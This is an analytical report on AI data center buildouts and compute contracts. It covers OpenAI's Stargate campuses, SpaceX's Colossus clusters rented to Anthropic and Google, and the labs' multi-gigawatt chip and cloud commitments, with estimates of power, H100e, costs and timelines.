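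The evidence on Abilene is unusually good, but estimates of its power still differ. Epoch AI's six estimates of whole-site power range from 139 to 190 MW per building. It settled on 147 MW, which puts the campus at 1.2 GW, while the highest estimate would put it at 1.5 GW.

### The other US sites

In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced five more sites. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025) put the new total at nearly 7 GW and $400 billion, toward a goal of 10 GW. By April 2026 Stargate had seven US sites, and Epoch AI projected that together they would exceed 9 GW of whole-site power by 2029. The table shows the six sites other than Abilene. The H100e figures and dates for Shackelford County and New Mexico come from two newer Epoch AI logs, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, both from July 2026.

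| Site | Latest reported progress | Expected completion | Whole-site power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Steel frames for three of ten buildings (April 2026) | November 2028 | 2.0 GW | 3.6 million |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Structural work, no finished roofs (June 2026) | End of 2028 | 2.2 GW | 5.1 million |
| Milam County, Texas | Frame and roofing for first building (March 2026) | Late 2028 | 1.2 GW | 2.5 million |
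| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Foundations (February 2026) | Late 2028 | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Foundations for first building (March 2026) | Late 2028 | 1.4 GW | 2.9 million |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Some land cleared (February 2026) | Unknown | Under 0.3 GW | Under 0.3 million |

With Abilene, the seven sites add up to about 9.6 GW and 18 million H100e, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. All of this capacity is meant for OpenAI. SoftBank is due to own the chips in Milam County and Lordstown, and Oracle is due to own those at the other sites.

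The six unfinished sites are projected to have about seven times Abilene's electrical power but 17 times its computing power, because Epoch AI assumes they will use newer chips. Abilene gets about 1,240 H100e from each megawatt of IT power. The first building in Shackelford County should get 2,200, and the later ones about 3,000, from Nvidia's Rubin generation. If those chips are late or slower than planned, the sites could open on time and still fall short of their projected H100e.

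The headline figure of $500 billion is harder to match to these sites. Epoch AI considers about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power typical, and at that rate all seven would cost just under $300 billion. Either the companies expect to pay much more per gigawatt, or the $500 billion covers more than these seven campuses.

The New Mexico campus has the largest projected computing power and perhaps the least certain date. Oracle plans to run the campus, also known as Project Jupiter, on fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. In April, Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators in the earlier design. But the fuel cells need a gas pipeline, and in August The Next Web (2026) reported that the pipeline's opening had been delayed from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027.

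In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from part of a contract. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 date, and was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle says the project is still on schedule. SemiAnalysis thinks the gas problems could delay it by a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Epoch AI's date of December 2028 is a year later than the one in the site's stormwater permit, but it was set before the notice. A two-year delay would remove 5.1 million H100e, more than a quarter of the Stargate total, from any forecast for the start of 2030.

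Lordstown is also uncertain, because the site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to make AI servers, and the town has banned future data centers.

### The SB Energy lease in Ohio

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the largest single addition to its plans, a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus. The lease is for about 8 GW of IT power, nearly ten times what Abilene has. News reports often give the campus's size as 10 GW, but that is the minimum amount of new energy infrastructure planned for the project.

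The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, mostly over existing power lines. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction runs through 2032. If capacity rose in a straight line from 0.8 GW at the end of 2028 to 8 GW at the end of 2032, about 4.4 GW would be running at the end of 2030. At New Mexico's projected 2,900 H100e per megawatt, that would be nearly 13 million H100e.

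OpenAI pays only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus, so another party has to bear the risk that it goes unused. Much of that risk falls on Nvidia, whose chips the campus will use exclusively. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, describes a $1.5 billion Nvidia investment in SB Energy and a financial backstop for the first 4.25 GW. Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant is found. If SB Energy then had to sell the site for less than its value, Nvidia would pay the difference, up to $105 billion.

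The 8 GW counts as contracted capacity, but OpenAI says development still depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. This campus and the seven Stargate sites together have nearly 20 GW of planned whole-site power, of which about 1.2 GW, or 6%, is running.

### From land clearing to a gigawatt

Abilene probably took about 29 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of whole-site power. The first building took 16 months, and the other seven followed over the next 13. In September 2026 the campus had six buildings and 0.88 GW, so it passed 1 GW only when a seventh opened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had forecast in November 2025 that the campus would reach 1 GW in July 2026. Abilene therefore appears to have been about four months late, even though its first building was already running at the time of the forecast.

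The same article gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the large US sites it covered. Those times were mostly forecasts, since the first sites were not due to pass 1 GW until 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a more favorable figure of under two years from empty land to operation for the largest sites, but a site can be operational with only one building running.

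Measured build times also depend on the starting point. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible, or when local permits show that work has begun. Companies tend to mark the start later. Epoch AI dates the start of construction in Michigan to the last quarter of 2025, but the builder, Walbridge, broke ground on the $16 billion campus only in June 2026 (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). Measuring from the groundbreaking would make the build look about half a year shorter.

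Completion dates can be just as ambiguous. Vantage, the developer in Shackelford County, has said it will deliver the first building in late 2026. A state filing puts the end of construction in February 2027, and Epoch AI adds six months to install and test the equipment, which moves completion to August 2027. Shackelford should pass 1 GW of whole-site power with its fifth building in March 2028, 31 months after land clearing began, which is close to Abilene's pace. On these dates, Abilene is likely to remain the only Stargate site above 1 GW until 2028.

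### OpenAI's target for 2027

OpenAI has told investors to expect much faster growth than this. In its April 2026 memo, described by Quartz, the company said its capacity would reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year and 30 GW by 2030. Epoch AI dates the first target to 2027. To go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 10 GW at the end of 2027, capacity would have to grow 2.3 times a year. OpenAI grew faster than that in 2024 and 2025, when its capacity tripled each year, so the target looks plausible.

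The construction sites make it look much harder. Epoch AI expects Abilene to have 824 MW of IT power by the end of 2027 and Shackelford County to have 420 MW, a total of about 1.2 GW. OpenAI once said that Milam County and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, though Epoch AI expects Milam County to finish a year later than that. If OpenAI is right, adding the roughly 1.7 GW it was already using outside Abilene brings the total to about 4.4 GW. The Wisconsin and Michigan sites might open their first buildings in 2027 and add a few hundred megawatts. Even if builders finished all seven sites a year early, the sites would provide only about 7 GW of IT power.

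OpenAI would therefore need around 5 GW from elsewhere by the end of 2027. It rents widely outside Stargate. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD chips over six years. OpenAI would need about a dozen deals of that size, all delivered within 13 months, to reach 5 GW. Its supply agreements with chip makers cover many more gigawatts, but it would also need buildings and power to run those chips.

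The memo's figures suggest that the schedule was tight. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had identified just over 8 GW of capacity and, according to a source, could see where another 14 GW might come from. If the 8 GW included capacity already running, it fell short of the 2027 target. If it was additional, the total was barely 10 GW, which left no room for delays.

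Epoch AI's database is incomplete, so OpenAI may have large sites that outsiders have not found. But 10 GW would be nearly two thirds of the IT power at all 99 data centers in the database, whoever uses them, and outsiders would probably notice several gigawatts of construction for one company. OpenAI will probably miss the target in 2027, perhaps by half. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have discussed lowering their expectations for that year. However, Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says the expansion will continue.

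Delays at Stargate could also make compute scarcer for other customers. The Stargate campuses are new capacity built for OpenAI, so they take few existing chips away from others. If the campuses open late, OpenAI has more reason to rent from companies such as TensorWave, whose chips other customers could otherwise rent.

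## xAI's Colossus: a lab cluster that became rental capacity

The Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, started out serving a single lab, xAI, just as the whole Abilene campus serves OpenAI. In 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, began renting them out, and by December its customers were probably using more than two thirds of the computing power. Nearly all of that went to Anthropic and Google, which were already among the largest users of AI compute.

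### From 100,000 chips to 1.75 million H100e

xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building, so it did not have to build one. SpaceX told investors that the project took 122 days, according to 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The claim is roughly right. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a dated log of the site, work starts on April 24, 2024, and 100,000 H100s are running by September 2, 131 days later. Abilene's first building took 16 months.

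With gas turbines at the site, xAI also did not have to wait for a full grid connection. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that a single supplier, Solaris, had about 240 MW of turbines there, enough to meet most of the chips' power needs at the time.

The table combines the log for Colossus 1 with Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and, for November, Epoch AI's latest estimate.

| Date | Colossus 1 (H100e) | Colossus 2 (H100e) | Both sites (H100e) | IT power |
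|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 2025 | 276,000 | 0 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| December 2025 | 276,000 | 278,000 | 554,000 | 579 MW |
| April 2026 | 276,000 | 556,000 | 832,000 | 830 MW |
| June 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,388,000 | 1,286 MW |
| November 2026 | 276,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,751,000 | 1,586 MW |

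Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a later version with the same peak speed) and 30,000 Blackwells. Among the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, it was the largest from September 2024 until June 2025, when Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic passed it. In the fall of 2025 xAI replaced the site's air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the computing power was unavailable for several weeks.

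Colossus 2 has only Blackwell chips. xAI began clearing land at the end of February 2025 and had the first 110,000 chips running by mid-October. It added another 110,000 by April 2026 and 220,000 more by June. Epoch AI estimated that this brought the site to 946 MW of IT power, and its estimate was the same in September.

Under any of Epoch AI's usual ratios, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of whole-site power between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began. That is slower than the one year xAI had projected, but about twice as fast as Abilene. xAI relied on gas turbines, as it had at Colossus 1, and put them just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

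SpaceX's filing for its 2026 stock market listing supports these estimates. According to the filing, the first group of chips at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 processors and uses 210 MW. Satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. SiliconANGLE reports that SpaceX put its total computing capacity at 1.4 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 9% above Epoch AI's figure for June.

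Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 6, second to Amazon's Indiana campus. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 first. The 300 MW increase is about half of what Epoch AI had expected from the site's third building, due in February 2027, so part of that building may have opened early.

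### Why SpaceX rented it out

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models. According to the account of that report in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had wanted to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and train on all three. The links between them were too slow, and the site's aging network equipment made the problem worse. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of chips, while the newer campuses had mostly Blackwells.

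Both problems matter because a large model trains in short steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data, and then the chips combine their results before the next step begins. One slow chip or link can therefore hold up all the others. Serving a finished model to users is less vulnerable to such delays, since a small group of chips can answer each request without waiting for the rest. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve models.

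The slow links between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are a more convincing explanation than the mix of chips. About 87% of the chips at Colossus 1 are H100s or H200s, which have the same peak speed, and in February 2025 xAI said it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips at once. It could have kept training on the H100s and H200s and used the 30,000 Blackwells for something else. But by April 2026, Colossus 2 had twice as much computing power as Colossus 1, and without a fast connection between them, the older site could add little to the largest training runs.

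A site that is useless for the largest runs can still serve customers or run smaller experiments, but SpaceX apparently didn't have enough of that work to fill it. In its listing documents, quoted by The Deep Dive, the company called the Anthropic deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure" and said it expected to sign more contracts like it.

The rental income was also attractive. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build and equip. Anthropic's first contract was worth $15 billion a year, although it also covered part of Colossus 2, and SpaceX has to pay for electricity and staff. In the second quarter of 2026, when the rentals had barely begun, SpaceX's AI business lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $2.56 billion. In the third quarter, AI revenue rose to $7.6 billion (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), just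 over half of the company's total revenue of $14.6 billion (Boucher 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. For the third quarter, that share is almost certainly too high, because the $7.6 billion also includes SpaceX's own AI products and Cursor, a coding company it acquired. Anthropic alone provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Google was not yet paying its full fee. At the rates due from December, the rentals would bring in about $12.5 billion a quarter, which would probably make the claim true.

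Developing its own models also costs SpaceX rental income, since it could rent out every chip its engineers use. Udinmwen reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs and warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

### The contracts

SpaceX has three large rental customers. The third, Reflection AI, is a startup that develops open-source models.

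| Customer | Signed | Monthly fee | Full fee from | Planned end | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026, later expanded | $1.25 billion at first, then $3.1 billion | July 2026, then December 2026 | May 2029 | 90 days' notice, but for some capacity only after January or March 2027 |
| Google | June 2026 | $920 million | October 2026 | June 2029 | 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 |
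| Reflection AI | June 2026 | $150 million | July 2026 | End of 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |

Anthropic's agreement gave it all of Colossus 1, which the companies said had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, according to Quartz (2026). The fee also covered some chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), sets the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. The contract would be worth nearly $45 billion if it runs to the end (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

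Anthropic's monthly fee to SpaceX rises to $3.1 billion from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic was already paying more than the original fee in the third quarter, when its payments came to about $4.8 billion, or $1.6 billion a month. That was nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue and roughly half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in that quarter.

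Google's contract covers 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, which would be about 280,000 H100e. Google called it a short-term bridge to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for businesses. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by September 30, 2026. If it missed that date, Google could cancel after another month, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, argues that SpaceX had not yet built this capacity when it signed the contract. If the chips had been running, SpaceX would have charged the full rate immediately instead of giving up about $2.76 billion over three months. Google's right to take fewer chips for a lower fee also suggests both companies thought a delay was possible.

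The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since SpaceX may have wanted to use the chips itself until the fall, and Google began receiving some capacity before October. If it is correct, SpaceX had gone beyond renting out a site it couldn't use and was building new capacity for another lab, as a neocloud would.

Reflection AI rents Nvidia GB300 systems at Colossus 2. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total rent at about $6.3 billion through 2029. Nvidia invested around $800 million in Reflection in 2025, enough to pay just over five months of the rent.

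All three contracts are much less firm than their lengths suggest. They would be worth about $82 billion if they ran to their planned ends at the original fees. SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the agreements it signed in the second quarter, presumably because it counted only the months before a customer could leave.

SpaceX, like its customers, can cancel with 90 days' notice once any initial period is over, and Musk has said that SpaceX might have to take compute back from Anthropic if compute became extremely scarce. SpaceX could have recovered every chip covered by these three contracts by the end of June 2027. Colossus is therefore a less dependable source of compute for customers than the planned end dates imply, especially since SpaceX is most likely to want the chips back when they are hardest to replace.

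### Price cuts and returned chips

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 to $15.50 per chip-hour down to $10 to $12. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) puts the cut at 20% to 35%. SemiAnalysis has not published the report, but according to 凤凰网, Musk has since explained why SpaceX lowered Blackwell prices for some customers.

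The new price is about what Anthropic and Google pay for their much larger blocks. Google's contract, at $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, works out to $11.46 per chip-hour. Before the cut, a small customer paid about a third more than Google for the same kind of chip. Outsiders mostly need small clusters, so the end of that premium may matter more to them than any of the large contracts.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had publicly confirmed this by November 27. Epoch AI counts 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1, so Anthropic is probably giving up all the H200s there. SpaceX has started offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the late-November market price of $6.53.

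Anthropic's reasons are unclear, but the H200s may be a poor deal. Even at a discount, they cost more than Blackwells for the same peak computing power. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so SpaceX is asking $5 per H100e-hour. A Blackwell at $10 to $12 an hour counts as about 2.5 H100e, which works out to between $4 and $4.75 per H100e-hour.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, treats the returned chips and SpaceX's price cut as early signs of a looser rental market. He expects new limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad to free up more capacity. Market prices had also dropped from their peaks earlier in the fall. But the chips and the price cut are weak evidence of a surplus, because the cut only brought small clusters into line with bulk prices and the 50,000 H200s are about 5% of what Anthropic probably rents from SpaceX.

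The larger uncertainty is whether Anthropic will keep renting. Its executives told analysts in November that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027. That fits the contract, under which notice given at the end of March would take effect at the end of June. Musk first replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. He has also said Google wants more. Both sides have reasons not to be fully candid, as Anthropic may be negotiating a lower price and SpaceX needs investors to believe that demand will last.

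### How much went to outsiders

SpaceX does not publish how many chips each customer uses, but the fees allow a rough estimate. Google pays $920 million a month for about 278,000 H100e, or $4.53 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 940,000 H100e and Reflection's $150 million for about 45,000. Anthropic's original fee would pay for about 380,000 H100e, about 100,000 more than Colossus 1 has, which fits a contract for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

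| User | Estimated H100e, December 2026 | Share of both sites | Share of the three rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 940,000 | 54% | 74% |
| Google | 280,000 | 16% | 22% |
| Reflection AI | 45,000 | 3% | 4% |
| SpaceX and any smaller customers | 490,000 | 28% | |

Reflection is the only one of the three large customers that is not a frontier lab. It has about 3% of the computing power at Colossus and 4% of what the three rent in total. The estimate for Anthropic is the least certain because Anthropic rents both old and new chips and may pay a different price. If it pays the equivalent of $10 to $12 per Blackwell-hour, it has 900,000 to 1.07 million H100e. Reflection's share of the two sites stays close to 3% across that range.

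The outsiders' share of the two sites is better measured without Google, because Gemini Enterprise runs Google DeepMind's models and its customers don't control the chips. Google could arguably count as an outsider, since it says it needs the chips for its cloud customers, and including it would raise the share to about 18%.

The estimate excludes smaller customers, who rent small clusters of Blackwells from SpaceX. The number of chips they rent is not public, but every 10,000 would add about 1.4 percentage points to the outsiders' share, so even 50,000 would raise it only to about 10%. The returned H200s could add almost 3 points if outsiders rent all of them. The total would still be small, at about twice Reflection's share.

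Cursor, also an outside user at first, agreed in April 2026 to share data and intellectual property with SpaceX in return for compute. It used Colossus 2 to train its coding model, Composer. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, so Cursor's use of Colossus now counts as SpaceX's own.

The rentals therefore mostly moved compute from one frontier lab to others. Anthropic probably rents 940,000 H100e, equal to almost 80% of its entire fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX's fleet at the two sites more than tripled in 2026, from 554,000 to 1.75 million H100e, but the amount left for its own models may have fallen slightly. In mid-2026, before Google's contract and the larger Anthropic fee took effect, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX's lab still had around 1.1 million H100e.

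Colossus added more than 1.2 million H100e to total cloud capacity in 2026. Excluding the frontier labs' share, the known addition is about 45,000, plus the small clusters. Open capacity, which a new customer could get within weeks, grew by even less, since the H200s will not be available until 2027.

A much larger amount of compute could reach the market in mid-2027 if Anthropic leaves. Its 940,000 H100e would equal more than a tenth of the upper limit for all cloud customers outside the five labs at the end of 2025. SpaceX could use those chips for its own models or rent more to Google. To replace Anthropic's payments with revenue from outside customers, SpaceX would need about 20 customers the size of Reflection.

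## Multi-gigawatt chip and cloud contracts

Anthropic's leases from SpaceX gave it chips within weeks or months, but at a high price and with a short notice period. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to get most of their future compute through contracts for chips and data centers that do not exist yet, which is slower but cheaper. Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

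### How a lab reserves capacity

Large deals often begin with a letter of intent, in which two companies announce that they plan to sign a contract. Either can usually still back out. A binding contract sets the terms, often including a minimum payment. Anthropic has to spend a minimum amount with Amazon and Google, and if it spends less, it owes them the difference. It can end these contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

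Suppliers deliver large orders in stages and earn the money only as they hand over each block of capacity. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. That right could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

A lab can also reserve a building before it orders the chips, so that it can choose the best chips available when the building is ready. Anthropic does this under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that other companies run for it. The first of these sites opened in 2026. Some of the power and data center contracts last 20 years, four times as long as Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom.

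Suppliers often invest in the labs that buy from them, sometimes in stages tied to deliveries. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, which become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

These contracts take capacity off the market years before it exists. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year Anthropic lease of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus that the developer TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. A startup looking for compute in 2028 can't rent that space, even though it was still unfinished when TeraWulf reported the lease. When the campus opens, it may add to total cloud capacity, but it won't add to the capacity available to customers other than AI labs.

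However, outsiders probably lose less than 401 MW. Developers use a tenant's promise to pay as security for construction loans, so some of these buildings would not exist without a lab as tenant. Outsiders lose more from the labs' use of inputs that are scarce regardless of the tenant, such as chips and grid connections, which would otherwise have gone to other projects.

### OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

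In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced three chip agreements totaling 26 GW, nearly 14 times the capacity it had at the end of that year.

| Supplier | Capacity | Form of agreement | Investment or shares | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Investment reduced to $30 billion |
| AMD | 6 GW | Signed supply agreement | OpenAI may get up to 160 million AMD shares | First racks running |
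| Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet | None announced | Unclear |

Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI put each gigawatt of computing capacity into use, but the plan never became a binding contract. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in early 2026, and predicts that OpenAI will receive Nvidia's new Rubin chips that fall.

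Nvidia's largest known commitment to OpenAI's expansion is now its guarantee for the Ohio campus, and that guarantee also shrank during negotiations. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion in chip financing. *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) reports that by August the guarantee had fallen to $105 billion, which Nvidia gave in return for being the campus's only chip supplier.

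Under the AMD agreement, by contrast, the supplier offers shares to its customer. OpenAI can buy them for a cent each as it takes delivery of more chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The first gigawatt was due to start arriving in the second half of 2026, and AMD met that date. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that the first Helios racks, each with 72 of AMD's MI455X chips, were running at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (杨, 2026, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*).

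OpenAI was probably still far from having a gigawatt of AMD's chips. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, that would equip about a third of a gigawatt, and the revenue also includes ordinary server processors and sales to other customers. AMD expected deliveries to rise sharply in the fourth quarter, and OpenAI plans to speed up its own deployment through 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

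Broadcom agreed to help develop and supply chips that OpenAI designs, with deliveries from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029. This is probably the least certain of the three agreements, because it began as a term sheet, which only outlines a contract, and because it depends on OpenAI, which had never made an AI chip.

The bigger problem with the 26 GW is that OpenAI had identified only about 8 GW of capacity by April 2026, so at least two thirds of the chips had no known building to go in. The agreements are better seen as options that OpenAI can use if it finds the sites, power and money.

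### Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave

Anthropic's contracts are easier to assess because its stock market filing gives minimum payments. The table uses the amounts from the November 2 version of the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The capacities for Amazon and Google come from an Anthropic statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and may not cover exactly the same purchases as the payments.

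| Supplier | Capacity | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Google | 5 GW, with Broadcom | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Microsoft | | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Amazon's Indiana campus, the main part of Project Rainier, was the largest known source of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. The April 2026 agreement adds as much as 5 GW, and Amazon aimed to have 1 GW of it running on Trainium chips by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

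Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon probably covers much less than 5 GW. Forkast describes another Anthropic contract, for 133 MW in Norway, that costs $10 billion over six years, or about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI seems to have been paying almost exactly the same rate at the end of 2025. At that price, Anthropic's $11 billion a year to Amazon would pay for about 0.9 GW. Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, so the payment may cover closer to 2 GW. Anthropic can apparently decide later whether to buy the rest.

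The amount of computing power in the Amazon agreement also depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 needs 871 watts of IT power, so a gigawatt would run about 1.15 million of them. Each has about 0.66 times the computing power of an H100, so a gigawatt would provide roughly 750,000 H100e, equivalent to 63% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The full 5 GW would provide 3.8 million H100e.

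That estimate is low because Amazon will probably use newer chips for much of the order. If those chips matched the 2,900 H100e per megawatt projected for OpenAI's New Mexico campus, 5 GW would provide 14.5 million H100e. If Amazon's gigawatts refer to whole-site power, all of these figures are about a sixth too high.

The Google capacity comes through several contracts, including the cloud agreement in the table. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPUs between 2028 and 2031, but leaves this out of its total commitments because the amount depends on deliveries and prices. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, leases equipment directly to Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts those leases at $161.2 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Google.

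One reason for leasing directly is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic expects direct leases to make up a growing share of its compute.

The CoreWeave contract, signed in April 2026, is small by comparison. Cape Fear Advisors cites a reported value of $6.8 billion over several years. Even if the contract lasts only three years, $6.8 billion would pay for about 180 MW at the price of the Norwegian contract. But neoclouds such as CoreWeave are a main source of compute for smaller customers, so this contract may affect outsiders more than the same capacity on a campus built for Anthropic would.

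### Total commitments and annual spending

Anthropic's commitments totaled $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing, most of it for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Eight days later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

Anthropic has taken on most of these commitments since the end of 2025, when it had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By the end of June 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion. Later agreements added about $245 billion.

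The total overstates what Anthropic is certain to pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel. The SpaceX leases, worth up to $120.5 billion, probably account for more than half of that $213.8 billion. The remaining $680 billion or so of the total is a firmer commitment.

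About half of the total also falls after 2030, too late to affect the labs' compute in the period this report covers. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur around $448 billion by the end of 2030. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, 77% more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. The rest averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

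These amounts are a poor forecast of Anthropic's spending late in the decade. If it continues to buy compute 12 to 18 months ahead, it has not yet signed contracts for much of the compute it will use in 2029 and 2030.

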